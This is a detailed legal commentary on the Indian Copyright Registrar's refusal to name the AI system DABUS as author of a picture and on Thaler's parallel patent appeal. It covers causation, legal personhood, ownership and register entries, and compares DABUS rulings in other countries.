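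The Registrar has a stronger argument from the wording of clause (vi), which differs from that of the other clauses. After consulting dictionaries, the Registrar concluded that "causes the work to be created" refers to whoever is responsible for a work coming into existence, rather than the instrument that produces it. The order quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of "create", "to cause something new to happen or exist", which supports this reading more strongly than the Registrar noticed. Parliament could have named the immediate cause by writing "the person who creates the work". Instead it wrote "causes the work to be created", which puts one step between the person and the creation, just as someone who causes a wall to be built has usually hired a builder.

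The Registrar refused to read Thaler's two kinds of cause into the Act, which does not mention upstream, downstream, immediate or operative causes. The question is one of "legally attributable causation", so the device that generated the final pixels does not displace the person who brought about the work.

That is slightly unfair to Thaler's argument. He claimed authorship for DABUS because the composition took shape inside it, during the middle stages of the process. His claim did not rest on DABUS coming last in the sequence or producing the pixels, which any printer or screen could do. Elsewhere the Registrar described the system's role as "admittedly at the intermediate stage", which is closer to Thaler's account, but counted this against DABUS too.

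The Registrar replies to the point about composition that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work". A system can run by itself after someone starts it and still operate within an architecture, purpose and rules that a person chose. DABUS did not design itself, choose its training, supply its own material or decide that the picture should exist and be published. Thaler did not dispute this. DABUS's autonomy therefore explains how the picture came about, but does not make DABUS responsible for it.

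The Registrar's distinction is a persuasive reason not to treat DABUS as an independent artist, but it is weaker as a general account of conception, because Thaler did not conceive this picture either. He conceived a system that could make pictures, and there is no evidence that he had a railway tunnel among flowers in mind before the picture appeared, so the distinction works only if conceiving the process is enough.

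The Registrar's reasoning is also not entirely consistent in places. The Registrar criticised Thaler for assuming that the test was causal, but four paragraphs later held that the section adopts "a causation-based standard". The Registrar also refused to distinguish immediate causes from remote ones, but then found that Thaler's role "is not remote but has immediate nexus" with the picture. Some such distinction seems unavoidable, because Thaler's parents, his electricity supplier and the makers of his computers are all causes of the picture in some sense, and any workable test has to exclude them.

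### The photographer and the film consultant

The amicus curiae offered two American decisions as a guide to who should count, and the Registrar made use of both.

In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the photographer Napoleon Sarony sued a company that had sold lithographic copies of his photograph of Oscar Wilde. The company argued that a photograph is only a mechanical record of what was in front of the camera and has no author. The United States Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author, because the picture came from his choices about Wilde's pose and the arrangement of the scene. The court quoted English authorities that described the author as the "effective cause" of the picture and the "inventive or master mind".

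In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a federal appeals court applied that language to a film. Jefri Aalmuhammed had advised on the Islamic content of Spike Lee's *Malcolm X* and claimed to be a co-author. The court accepted that he had contributed a good deal but held that this did not make him an author, mainly because he had no control over the film. Lee could ignore his suggestions. A big film has dozens of creative contributors, and the court wanted a test that would identify who was in charge of the whole film.

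The Registrar concluded from these cases that an author is whoever conceived and supervised a work and had "ultimate creative control" over all of it. On this reasoning, Thaler was the mastermind and DABUS was at most a contributor.

The Registrar also said that neither decision was binding or supplied the governing standard, because both arose under a different statute. They served only to illustrate the difference between an instrument and the person to whom the law attributes a work. The Registrar wrote that the conclusion rested exclusively on Section 2(d)(vi) and the facts Thaler had disclosed.

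The caution was wise, because a court applying Indian law would have resolved both disputes without deciding who the mastermind was. Clause (iv) makes the person who takes a photograph its author, so Sarony would have won without any discussion of how he posed Wilde. Clause (v) makes a film's producer its author, however much creative control the director has. It is hard to argue that the mastermind test applies throughout Section 2(d) when two of its clauses identify the author without it.

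The American courts were also choosing between humans, at least one of whom had shaped what the audience would see. Aalmuhammed lost because Lee and the studio had the control he lacked. The decision does not establish that a person without control over a composition becomes its author when there is no other human to name. Thaler is in roughly that situation under the Registrar's order.

### Creative control and initiation

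The main published criticism of the causation finding rests on this difference. Nanda and Subramanian point out that the Registrar set out a test of ultimate creative control but decided the case by treating Thaler as the "initiator" of the work. They regard these as different tests. A person can conceive a system and start it running without being the mastermind behind the particular image it produces.

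The difference between starting a picture and deciding what goes in it hardly matters in most traditional art, because the same person usually does both. Sarony, for example, arranged the sitting and posed the sitter. With AI, the person who starts a picture may not decide what goes in it. Nanda and Subramanian therefore think the Registrar should have asked who exercised creative control over this picture's expressive elements, meaning its composition, colours and forms.

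Thaler would have difficulty passing a strict control test. The photographs, the words and perhaps the zone plate gave him some influence over the result, but nothing in his account suggests he chose the archway, the tracks or the position of the flowers. DABUS would not clearly pass either, since it is doubtful that a combination crossing an activation threshold amounts to creative control. The picture might well have no author under such a test.

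That is also the best reason to doubt that control is the right test. The Act uses the word "causes", and the Registrar explained that phrases such as "creative control" and "effective cause" were descriptive aids, not extra requirements. As with originality, a person who controlled the picture's expression would already be its artist under clause (iii), so clause (vi) matters mainly where someone starts a process and leaves the expression to a machine. On this defence, initiation was always the right test, and the use of American law caused the confusion.

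The Registrar made this defence harder to sustain by later reintroducing control. In rejecting Thaler's argument about the word "person", the Registrar wrote that the author's "creative control" and "proximate and material arrangements" must be enough to make it fair to say that this person caused the work. In the same passage, the Registrar warned that it is not enough to find a human somewhere in the work's causal history, or a person upstream from an autonomous process. Thaler could quote that warning almost word for word in his appeal, because he says he was a person upstream from an autonomous process.

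Nanda and Subramanian are right that the order contains two tests, but that does not make the result wrong. The High Court could uphold the finding on the statutory words alone, without the references to control, provided it can explain what a person must do beyond starting a machine.

### How much weight the design can carry

According to the Registrar, owning, designing or developing a computer system does not by itself make someone the author of everything it produces. The person's actions must also have a "legally sufficient connection" to the origin of a particular work.

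The limit is necessary because otherwise the designer of a widely used image generator could claim authorship of every picture anyone made with it. But the Registrar then relied heavily on Thaler's role as designer. In the passage on autonomy, the Registrar repeatedly referred to the person who designed, conceived or configured the system, and concluded that whoever designed and started the process remains the cause of the work, however autonomously the system then runs.

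The decisive paragraph of the order lists what Thaler did: he created and configured the system, supplied his own photographs, curated the words, wrote descriptions linking the photographs and words, and started the process that led to the picture. The Registrar considered these acts "cumulatively" and noted that no one else had done any of them.

Not all of the listed acts relate to this picture in particular. Creating the system is design, which the Registrar had just said is not enough. Configuring it could be general or specific, and the order does not say which. The Registrar described the photographs and words as the inputs for this particular work, but Thaler published the picture as one of a series, and the same training material may have contributed to many of the images. The only listed act that must be specific to the picture is starting the process that produced it, and the order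 does not describe how Thaler did that.

Better evidence was available in Imagination Engines' own account, which describes someone installing the zone plate and allowing connections to be cut at random. If Thaler made those choices about a particular run of the system, they connect him to the picture much more directly than his general work on DABUS does. The Registrar mentioned neither choice. The High Court could ask about them, though it might prefer to decide the appeal on the material the Registrar had.

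Even without that evidence, the finding is defensible on its facts. The limit on designers matters most when one person builds a system and another uses it. If Thaler had sold DABUS to a gallery, and the gallery had loaded it with its own photographs and switched it on, Thaler could rely only on his design and the gallery would have the stronger claim. But Thaler designed the system, supplied the material and operated it, so he is the person who caused the work to be created whichever of these roles the law treats as the cause. The Registrar therefore did not need to decide the relative weight of the roles.

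This approach makes the order less useful for deciding how much a person must do in later cases. The order establishes that Thaler's six contributions together were sufficient, but not which of them could have been left out.

### Credit for a composition that Thaler did not choose

The findings on causation and originality together raise Thaler's complaint about misplaced credit again. The Registrar found the picture original partly because nobody had fixed its composition in advance, and then named Thaler as the person who could be its author. Thaler therefore seems to get credit for a composition that was found original partly because he had not chosen it.

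In criticizing the originality test, Singhal argues that originality concerns the relation between an author and a work, namely whether this author originated it and used skill and judgment. People normally overlook the first part of the test because a human work that is not a copy must have come from the person who made it. With an autonomous system that inference can fail, so showing that nobody copied the picture does not show that it originated with Thaler.

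The Registrar answered by reading the two provisions together. On this reading, Section 13 requires the work to have enough independent expressive character, and Section 2(d)(vi) then identifies the person to whom the law attributes it. That person need not have "manually selected every expressive element of the final output". This can be correct only if attribution is a legal decision about responsibility, not a description of who thought of what. The Act's treatment of films shows that it can work this way, but the comparison is imperfect because the Act does not require films to be original.

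A painter who drips paint onto a canvas is considered the painting's author, even though the painter does not determine where every drop lands and intends the result to be partly unpredictable. A person can therefore leave a composition partly to chance and still be its author. The comparison with Thaler is not exact, because the painter watches the canvas and decides when to stop. If Thaler looked through what DABUS had produced and kept this image, he made a similar decision, but the order does not establish whether he did.

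The strongest reply to Thaler's complaint is that clause (vi) already contains the disclosure he wants, because it applies only to computer-generated works. Naming Thaler as author under that clause would mean that a computer generated the picture and that he caused it to do so, both of which he accepts. It would not mean that he painted the picture or could have painted it. The Registrar weakened this reply by writing that the author "is always the creator of the final work". Thaler refuses to make that claim about himself, and it is untrue of many film producers.

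The two findings fit together best if the picture's originality rests partly on what Thaler contributed, because a court can then examine a person's selection and preparation. That would answer much of Singhal's objection. The High Court would also have to accept that preparing the conditions for an unknown picture can be enough to make someone its author, which goes further than any of the earlier Delhi judgments.

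Thaler could be worse off if the court accepts his account of causation and holds that his role was too remote to have caused the picture to be created. DABUS would still have to be a "person" to qualify in his place. If it is not, nobody satisfies Section 2(d)(vi), and Thaler loses the claim to authorship that the Registrar left open to him.

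## Whether a machine can be a person under the Copyright and Patents Acts

Section 2(d)(vi) gives authorship to "the person" who causes a work to be created, so Thaler must show both that DABUS caused the work to be created and that it is a person. He gave the Registrar several reasons why DABUS could be a person, then abandoned the most ambitious one. His patent appeal in the same court raises the same question under a differently worded statute.

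### The definition of "person"

The Copyright Act does not define "person", so the default definition for India's central legislation applies. Under Section 3(42) of the General Clauses Act, 1897, the word includes "any company or association or body of individuals, whether incorporated or not". Thaler relied on the word "includes". The definition lists some non-human persons and leaves the list open, so in his view nothing limits Section 2(d)(vi) to human beings.

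The Registrar did not dispute that some persons are not human. The disagreement is about things with no legal status. According to the Indian Copyright Office, a "person" in the Act is someone or something the law already recognises, with the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and bear liabilities. Singhal reads the definition in the General Clauses Act the same way, as including companies and similar bodies but not anything that lacks legal personality.

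The Registrar's test is slightly too strict. An unincorporated association, such as a village cricket club, generally has no legal existence apart from its members, yet the definition expressly covers it. The order does not record Thaler making this point, and it would not have helped him much. A club is a group of people who can each own property and go to court, so a judge could loosen the test enough to include the club and still exclude DABUS.

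The word "includes" in the definition of "person" is also not enough to support Thaler's argument. An inclusive definition adds the listed items to a word's ordinary meaning, and the ordinary meaning of "person" is a human being. DABUS is not a human being, a company or a body of individuals, so Thaler needs the court to recognise a new kind of person. That is a much larger request than asking it to read the definition generously.

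### Companies that are authors of films

Thaler next argued that the Act already has authors who are not human, namely the companies that produce films. In support, he cited the Copyright Office's practice manual and a 2018 decision, *Thiagarajan Kumararaja v. Capital Film Works*. He also relied on *Raghubans Narain Singh*, a Supreme Court decision reported in 1967, for the rule that a word that recurs in a statute should keep the same meaning unless the context shows otherwise. If "person" covers a company in the definition of a producer, he said, it cannot mean only a human being in Section 2(d)(vi).

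The Registrar answered that each clause of Section 2(d) is self-contained, so the choice of the producer as a film's author in clause (v) cannot be applied to computer-generated works. Parliament made that choice for reasons peculiar to films, which have many contributors and need someone to raise the money, hire the crew and see the project through.

This reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of the order. When discussing causation, the Registrar had drawn a single "legislative philosophy" from all the clauses and used it to interpret clause (vi). The Registrar also missed that the comparison with films could help identify the author. Thaler took the initiative and responsibility for the picture, much as a producer does for a film, so if the film clause is any guide to clause (vi), it suggests that he is the author.

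The better reply is that the rule in *Raghubans Narain Singh* applies but counts against Thaler. If "person" has one meaning throughout the Act, the Registrar wrote, it must be "the same legal meaning and not merely the same grammatical meaning". Company law makes a production company a person when it is incorporated, independently of the Copyright Act. Clause (v) only decides which existing person counts as the film's author. Nothing has given DABUS a comparable status, so clause (vi) cannot identify it as an author.

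Thaler also slightly misdescribed the text when he told the Registrar that "person" appears in clause (v). That clause says only "the producer", and "person" appears in the separate definition of a producer. Clause (iv) is a closer comparison, since it makes "the person taking the photograph" the author of a photograph. If a machine can be a person in clause (vi), the same-meaning rule would allow it to be one in clause (iv) too. A wildlife camera triggered by a passing deer could then be the author of its pictures, which a court would be very unlikely to accept.

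The argument does support authorship by companies. If "person" includes a company in the definition of a producer, it probably includes one in clause (vi), and an animation studio that runs its own AI system could claim to be the author without naming an employee. The Registrar came close to agreeing, describing a person as natural or, "where the statute so permits", juristic. The High Court would have to reconcile company authorship with the older Delhi judgments that require a human author, although none of them interpreted this clause.

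### Idols and their human representatives

Thaler's most striking comparison was with Hindu idols, which can own property and sue in Indian courts.

The doctrine grew out of disputes over religious gifts. Worshippers gave land and money to temple and household deities, and courts under British rule had to decide who owned the gifts. The donor had given the property away, and the priest was not supposed to treat it as his own. English trust law did not fit well because donors often appointed no trustee. The courts came to treat the idol as the owner in law, with a human manager called a shebait looking after its property and worship.

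By 1925 the Privy Council in London, then India's final court of appeal, regarded the legal personality of a Hindu idol as long settled. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, members of a Calcutta family disagreed about whether one of them could move the family's idol to his own house during his turn of worship. The Privy Council refused to treat the idol as ordinary movable property and sent the case back so that the idol could have a representative with no stake in the dispute.

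In its 2019 judgment on the disputed religious site at Ayodhya, the Supreme Court of India explained that courts give legal personality to the donor's pious purpose, which the idol embodies, so that the property stays devoted to that purpose. The court declined to treat the land itself as a juristic person.

The comparison with idols is that if a stone image can hold rights and act through a shebait, DABUS could be an author and act through Thaler. Thaler was apparently no longer pressing this argument by the end of the hearings, but Thyagarajan reported at the time that the Registrar still rejected it, along with the comparison with companies.

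The Registrar's reason was that "legal personality precedes representation", meaning that a representative exercises rights that someone or something already has. A child can sue through a guardian because the child is already a person. A company can act through its directors only after it is incorporated, and a shebait can act for an idol because the courts had already accepted that the idol can hold property. If representation could come first, anybody could turn a car or a laptop into a legal person by offering to sign documents for it.

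This is sound, but it helps Thaler that judges made idols juristic persons case by case, without a statute. Judges have also applied statutory words that seem to describe humans to idols. In 1969, for example, the Supreme Court held that the tax authorities could assess a Hindu deity as an "individual". The Registrar, an administrative official, had good reason to leave any new kind of legal person to Parliament, but a High Court has somewhat more freedom.

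It would still need a reason to use that freedom. Idols became legal persons because property dedicated to a religious purpose needed an owner other than the donor or the priest. That reason does not apply to DABUS, because nobody has dedicated anything to it and Thaler claims the copyright for himself.

### Author for attribution only

During the proceedings, Thaler expressly gave up the claim that DABUS is a juristic person. He accepted that it cannot own property, enforce rights, assign copyright or bear legal obligations. He still asked for it to be named as author "for the limited purpose of accurately recording the provenance" of the picture, with every practical right going to him.

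The concession removed some of the stranger consequences of his case, such as DABUS suing an infringer. But he can no longer rely on the most natural reading of "person", and has to argue that the word in clause (vi) can describe something that is not a person anywhere else in the law. The amicus curiae objected that DABUS cannot be capable enough to be an author but incapable of holding the rights that authors ordinarily get.

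The main difficulty with treating a machine as an author in name only is that first ownership, moral rights and the length of protection under the Copyright Act all depend on who the author is. Thaler's split between a machine author and a human owner leaves a gap in the chain of title.

Moral rights protect an author's personal connection with a work. Under Section 57, an author can claim authorship and object to a distortion or mutilation that would harm the author's honour or reputation, even after selling the copyright. Singhal notes that these rights have had no end date since a 2012 amendment, and argues that they make no sense for a system with no personality or reputation to protect.

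If a hotel bought the copyright in the picture, covered the flowers with its logo and printed the result on its menus, Thaler could try to object under Section 57 only if he were the author. If DABUS were the author, the right to object would belong to something that cannot exercise it. Section 57 also governs attribution. Thaler wants DABUS to have credit without rights, but the Act treats credit as a right that someone must be able to claim.

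The length of copyright is a harder problem, because under Section 22 the 60 years of protection run from the author's death, and DABUS does not die. On one reading, the 60 years would never begin and the copyright would last forever, which Parliament can hardly have intended. Singhal prefers to read the Act as providing no term for such a work. Section 16 allows no copyright except under the Act, so on this reading, naming DABUS as the author could leave Thaler with no copyright to own.

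He might propose measuring the term by his own life. That would be sensible, but only because it treats him as the author.

Section 22 is also hard to apply when the author is a company. Parliament avoided this problem for films by protecting them for 60 years from publication, whoever the producer is. It made no equivalent rule for computer-generated works, so if a company were the author of one, the term under Section 22 would again depend on the death of an author that does not die. Either Parliament overlooked this or it expected the person in clause (vi) to be human. The Copyright Office took the second view in its letter of 7 May 2026, writing that Sections 22 and 57 presuppose "a human author possessing legal personality and juridical will".

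The Registrar's findings do not go that far, as they refer throughout to legally recognised persons and do not discuss either section. The High Court can reject DABUS without choosing between these views, because a machine does not qualify under either. To rule more broadly that companies qualify, however, the court would have to address the missing term.

### A question the Registrar called academic

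The order is unclear about whether the Registrar decided any of this. In paragraph 128, the Registrar says that once DABUS is found not to have caused the picture, the question whether it is a person "becomes academic and need not be determined". In the next sentence, he adds that "in any event" DABUS lacks the attributes of a person and that Thaler has not argued otherwise. In paragraph 189, the Registrar formally holds that the law does not recognise DABUS as a natural or juristic person and that the register cannot show it as author. Thyagarajan quoted this holding when reporting the appeal.

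How much Thaler has to overturn on appeal depends on whether personhood was academic or paragraph 189 is an independent ground. If personhood was academic, the refusal to enter DABUS rests on the finding that Thaler caused the picture. He can challenge that finding because the Registrar conflated initiation and control. If he succeeded, he could argue that nothing was left to support the refusal and that the Registrar should consider personhood properly for the first time. If paragraph 189 is an independent ground, he has to defeat both it and the finding that he caused the picture.

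The second reading is more likely to prevail. Decision-makers often use "in any event" to introduce an alternative reason in case the main one fails, and paragraph 189 lists personhood separately from causation. The High Court could also decide for itself whether software is a "person", even if the Registrar had not addressed the point, because it is a question of law.

Justice Kaurav might find it easier to start with whether DABUS is a person, because deciding that it is not requires little more than the statute and Thaler's own concession. Deciding who caused the picture means weighing disputed descriptions of what Thaler and DABUS each did. But a ruling only that DABUS is not a person would leave open whether Thaler himself is the author, which matters more to other people who use AI systems.

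### The patent on a fractal container

Thaler's other Indian case concerns a food container that he says DABUS invented. Its wall has a fractal profile, a pattern of pits and bulges that repeats at different scales. The wall is roughly uniform in thickness, so a pit on the outside forms a bulge on the inside. Two containers can lock together when the bulges of one fit into the pits of the other, and flexible walls let the user pull them apart.

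Thaler applied for an Indian patent on 5 May 2020, naming DABUS as the inventor. The application followed an international filing under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant seek patents in many countries through a single initial application. An examiner objected in October 2021, and Thaler cut his 20 claims to nine. The final hearing took place on 12 March 2026, after two adjournments at his side's request.

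On 15 April, Neeraj Kumar Meena, an Assistant Controller of Patents, refused the application on three grounds: the container lacked an inventive step, DABUS could not be an inventor, and Thaler had not proved his right to apply (Indian Patent Office, 2026). Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* (2026) counts only two grounds, because it treats inventorship and the right to apply as one. IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) describes the refusal as India's first substantive ruling on AI inventorship.

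The inventive-step ground has nothing to do with AI. A patentable invention must not be obvious to a skilled person in the field, here a packaging engineer. Meena started with a German document showing cylindrical containers with matching curved surfaces, then added earlier documents on threaded containers and on projections inside a metal can. Thaler replied that none of them showed a flexible fractal wall that joins containers without caps or threads. Meena answered that Thaler had supplied no test data showing that a fractal wall worked better than other interlocking shapes.

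Thaler's patent appeal may not produce a landmark judgment. Even if he wins on inventorship, he must overturn the finding that the container is obvious to get his patent, and the court could dismiss the appeal on that ground alone. His copyright case has no similar obstacle, since the Registrar found the picture original.

Thaler appealed, and on 30 July 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh issued notice. Intepat reports that the judge gave the Patent Office six weeks to reply and listed the case for 18 September. Patel (2026), in *Delhi High Court to test India's approach to AI-assisted patents*, presents the appeal as a possible test of whether India will be more flexible than Britain and the United States. The title's "AI-assisted" is misleading, because Thaler says no human invented the container. Intepat points out that the refusal does not settle how much a human must contribute when using AI as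 a tool.

### "True and first inventor"

Under Section 6 of the Patents Act, 1970, the "true and first inventor", that inventor's assignee, or a deceased inventor's legal representative can apply for a patent. The Act defines "true and first inventor" only by exclusion. Under Section 2(1)(y), the term does not include a person who first imports an invention into India, or to whom someone abroad first communicates it. The exclusion departs from earlier English law, which had allowed importers to count as inventors.

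Thaler argued that these two exclusions are the only ones and that neither mentions machines. He also cited Section 2(1)(s), under which "person" includes the Government, as evidence that the word covers more than human beings. He said that if the law does not recognise an AI inventor, real inventions will fall outside the patent system.

Meena read the definitions together with the sections on procedure. An applicant has to identify the inventor in a declaration and, if they are different people, prove how the right to apply passed from the inventor to the applicant. An inventor in this scheme can hold rights, assign them and leave them to someone at death. The Government can own property and be sued, so its inclusion in the definition of "person" did not help DABUS. Neither Thaler's ownership of the source code and the computer nor a standard declaration in his international application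 proved that the right to apply had passed to him.

The main conclusion is persuasive, but some of the reasoning goes too far. Meena wrote that juristic persons exist only where a statute creates them, but idols are juristic persons without one. Meena also inferred that an inventor must be human from the rule that measures obviousness against a person skilled in the field. That person is a hypothetical standard for judging the invention, so the rule doesn't show who or what produced it. SpicyIP's *The Inventor is still Human* (2026) warns that this inference could make it harder to protect inventions that people develop with AI tools.

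Meena also relied heavily on the British Supreme Court's rejection of DABUS, calling the two countries' provisions materially identical. The provisions are similar in how rights pass from an inventor to an applicant. But the British statute defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, while the Indian one has no positive definition. This gives Thaler a little more room to argue in Delhi than he had in London, although the declarations and assignments still suggest that an inventor must have legal capacity.

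Thaler's statements have been inconsistent. Meena recorded that in his 2022 response Thaler acknowledged the objection that DABUS was not a "person" under the Patents Act. According to a written opposition to the patent, published by BananaIP, he had admitted that the relevant sections cover only natural persons. At the March 2026 hearing, however, his agent told Meena that an AI system could execute a proof of right if necessary. By the end of June, Thaler had told the Registrar that DABUS could not assign anything. Government lawyers in either appeal could quote his position in the other.

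The two statutes differ most when a machine did the creative work, because patent law has no equivalent of clause (vi). If DABUS devised the container but cannot be an inventor, Thaler may have nobody he can truthfully name as the inventor. His warning about inventions without protection therefore has more force in patent law than in the copyright case, where the Registrar offered to treat him as the author.

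An inventor in name only would also cause fewer problems under the Patents Act than an author in name only would under the Copyright Act. A patent lasts 20 years from its filing date, however long the inventor lives. Section 28 of the Patents Act allows a patent to mention a person as inventor without giving that person any rights in it. The section still uses the word "person", but it shows that Indian law can separate credit from ownership when Parliament provides for it.

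*The Thaler Decision in India and the Crisis of Anthropocentric Patent Theory*, a journal commentary, calls the refusal defensible under the present Act but inadequate for a time when humans and machines increasingly innovate together. This criticism is a reason for Parliament to reconsider the law. Meena took a similar view of a parliamentary committee's 2021 recommendation to create a separate category of rights for AI inventions, saying that the existing sections apply until Parliament acts on such advice.

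A ruling in one appeal would influence the other, because both raise the question of whether a statute can treat a machine as a person without saying so. A single judge of the High Court normally follows another single judge's ruling on the same point or refers the point to a larger Bench. But the two Acts are worded differently, so Justice Kaurav and Justice Singh could still reach different conclusions about Thaler's own position.

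### DABUS patents in other countries

Meena wrote that foreign courts had "uniformly" refused to recognise AI inventors. That is true of the final rulings Meena listed, but Thaler's results vary more than "uniformly" suggests. SpicyIP describes most of the outcomes below.

| Place | Outcome | Latest main ruling |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | The patent office granted a patent naming DABUS, without examining its substance | 2021 |
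| European Patent Office | The appeal board rejected DABUS as inventor; examiners also rejected a wording that named Thaler but credited DABUS | 2021 (appeal board) |
| Australia | One judge accepted DABUS; the Full Federal Court reversed the decision | 2022 |
| United States | The Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a natural person | 2022 |
| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice accepted Thaler as inventor, with a statement that he had prompted DABUS | 2024 |
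| Japan | The Intellectual Property High Court rejected DABUS | 2025 |
| Switzerland | The Federal Administrative Court accepted Thaler as inventor | 2025 |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court rejected DABUS in 2023; the High Court later rejected Thaler's attempt to name himself | 2025 |

Germany and Switzerland are the most useful comparisons for India. Neither country accepted a machine as an inventor, but Thaler could name himself and still disclose what DABUS had done. The Swiss court held that he had contributed enough to be named as the inventor by training the system, supplying its data and receiving its output. The Registrar relied on similar facts to identify him as the person who caused the picture to be created. Thaler's conditional offer to the Registrar in June 2026 would have led to a similar arrangement in the copyright register.

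Such a compromise failed in Britain. After losing in the Supreme Court, Thaler named himself as inventor on a related application while still saying that DABUS had conceived the container. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), Michael Tappin KC, a deputy judge of the High Court of Justice, agreed with the patent office that it could not accept the change. The form was "obviously defective" because Thaler's own account contradicted it.

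An inventor is supposed to have devised the invention, so Thaler could not claim to be the inventor while saying that DABUS had devised it. A corrected copyright application in India should not have the same problem, because clause (vi) would let him be the author while still claiming that DABUS composed the picture.

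## Ownership, the register and the orders open to the High Court

A corrected application would also solve an ownership problem, because the Registrar found no legal way for copyright in a picture authored by DABUS to have passed to Thaler.

### From author to owner

Sections 17 to 19 of the Act govern how copyright passes from the author, who is normally the first owner, to later owners. Section 18 lets an owner assign (transfer) all or part of the copyright. It also lets people assign copyright in a work that does not exist yet, and the transfer takes effect once the work exists. Section 19 requires an assignment to be in writing and signed by the assignor or an authorised agent.

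The document must also identify the work and set out the rights, duration, territory and payment. If it omits the duration, the assignment is presumed to last five years, and if it omits the territory, the assignment is presumed to cover India. As the Indian Copyright Office pointed out, these defaults only fill gaps in an otherwise valid assignment. They cannot make up for a missing document or an author who is unable to sign one.

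Anyone who claims to own a work by someone else therefore needs either an exception under Section 17 or a signed assignment. The courts expect the same proof in private lawsuits. In the Tech Plus Media ruling, as quoted by Mondaq, Justice Endlaw said the company had to disclose the work, its author and the agreement that gave the company the copyright.

Thaler had no assignment, and DABUS could not have made one because, as he accepts, it has no legal capacity. Section 19 allows an agent to sign, but Thaler could not have signed as DABUS's agent, since an agent's authority has to come from someone able to give it. An advance assignment of DABUS's future works would have failed for the same reason. That left the exceptions in Section 17, which Intellectual Property India sets out in full:

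| Work | First owner, instead of the author |
|---|---|
| Work by a newspaper or magazine's employee, for publication there | The proprietor, but only for publication in newspapers and magazines |
| Photograph, painting, portrait, engraving or film made for payment at someone's request | The person who requested it |
| Other work made in the course of employment | The employer |
| Speech delivered in public | The speaker, or the person on whose behalf the speaker delivered it |
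| Government work | The Government |
| Work made or first published under the direction or control of a public undertaking | The public undertaking |
| Work covered by special rules for international organisations | The organisation |

### Thaler's claim through commissioning and owning the machine

Thaler relied on Section 17(b), the exception for commissioned works. He argued that it reflects a wider principle, under which a work can belong from the start to the person "at whose instance and for whose benefit" someone else made it. He did not say that the picture fell squarely within the exception itself. He had built, trained and owned DABUS, and the picture existed because of his arrangements, so he said the copyright came directly to him without an assignment.

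His paraphrase omits section 17(b)'s condition that the work be made "for valuable consideration", meaning payment or something else of value given in exchange. Nobody paid DABUS, and it could not have agreed a price because it cannot make a contract. As the amicus curiae argued, the clause also covers only the kinds of work it lists. She added that the exception for employees did not apply either, because DABUS was not Thaler's employee.

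The Registrar never analysed Section 17(b). He or she omitted the clause when quoting Section 17 in the order and found only that Thaler had not established any exception. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* attributes the amicus's reading of the clause to the Registrar, but the order records it only as her submission. Thaler could raise the omission on appeal, but it would probably not help him much because the wording of the clause is so clearly against him.

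The Registrar did deal with his claim as the machine's owner, holding that owning a computer or software does not by itself give anyone the copyright in what it produces. This must be right, since a shop that hires out a camera does not own the copyright in the customer's photographs.

Thaler also pointed out that nobody else claimed the copyright. The Registrar replied that the lack of a competing claim does not entitle an applicant to an entry that contradicts the Act, partly because other people rely on the register. For example, a publisher who wants to print the picture on a calendar needs to know who can give permission. If the register lists one name as author and another as owner, with nothing to connect them, the publisher cannot tell whether the owner's permission is valid.

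The Registrar feared that such a publisher might face "competing claims and infringement proceedings". That is unlikely with this picture, because DABUS cannot sue and no one else has come forward. A more realistic danger is that the publisher pays Thaler for exclusive rights, a competitor copies the calendar, and the competitor's lawyers then show that Thaler had no rights to sell. The defence made this argument in a 2026 suit before the Delhi High Court, saying that a buyer could not assert copyright if the original owner had never had it. Lawyers for Google, one of the defendants, cited Thaler's American defeat.

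These problems would not arise if Thaler were the author, because section 17 would ordinarily make him the first owner and he would need neither an assignment nor a no-objection certificate. The Registrar said as much several times. The order's conclusion that Thaler "has failed to establish a legally sustainable basis" for claiming ownership applies only to the application as he presented it, with DABUS as author. The paragraph containing that conclusion doesn't state this limit, but the surrounding paragraphs make it clear.

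### The correction Thaler declined

Thaler declined this correction at the hearing on 24 June 2026. He asked instead to be named as author, with a remark in the register or on the certificate about DABUS's role.

The Registrar rejected the alternative mainly on procedural grounds. Thaler had not filed an amended form, proposed any wording for the remark or identified a provision that allowed it. The Registrar also treated his acceptance of authorship as conditional on the remark. An official can point out a defect and allow time to correct it, but cannot substitute a different author without being asked. In the Registrar's view, that would have meant "making and allowing a materially different application on the Applicant's behalf".

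Three days after the order, Abbott (2026) gave a different account in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works*. He wrote that Thaler's side "had proposed instead naming Dr Stephen Thaler" as author while explaining that the work was AI-generated, and he attributed the rejection to "a separate procedural issue". He did not mention a condition or a refusal to amend.

The order gives Abbott's version some support. Its summary of the alternative request records Thaler's side as saying that the remark lay "within the discretion of the Office". That sounds more like a request than a condition, because an official with discretion can refuse. If Thaler would have accepted authorship without the remark, the Registrar could have refused the remark and entered him as author. But the order also states plainly that he declined to amend the author's name, and neither account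 quotes what his lawyers said at the hearing. Thaler could have removed the doubt by filing a corrected form in the two months between the hearing and the decision.

The order leaves Thaler free to pursue a claim on corrected particulars, though Intepat notes that it does not specify a procedure. The obvious route is a fresh application, since the Registrar has rejected the old one. The Registrar also promised to consider a separate request for a neutral remark, but left open whether the rules allow one and whether it should succeed.

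Other parts of the order are less encouraging. The Registrar wrote that the register must record what the Act requires, "not what an applicant considers desirable or more informative". Taken literally, that would rule out every optional remark and leave the remarks column almost useless. The Act is more flexible. Under Section 44, as Intellectual Property India reproduces it, the register may contain the work's title, the names and addresses of its authors, publishers and owners, and "such other particulars as may be prescribed". The prescribed form has a column for remarks, so a remark has at least some basis in law.

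### Disclosing AI use in a register

The best argument for a remark is that an ordinary entry would omit a legally important fact. Section 44 calls for the author's name but not the clause under which that person qualifies, so an entry naming Thaler as author of an artistic work would look the same whether he had painted the picture himself or caused a computer to generate it. Clause (vi) covers the computer's role, but a person searching the register would not know that it applied.

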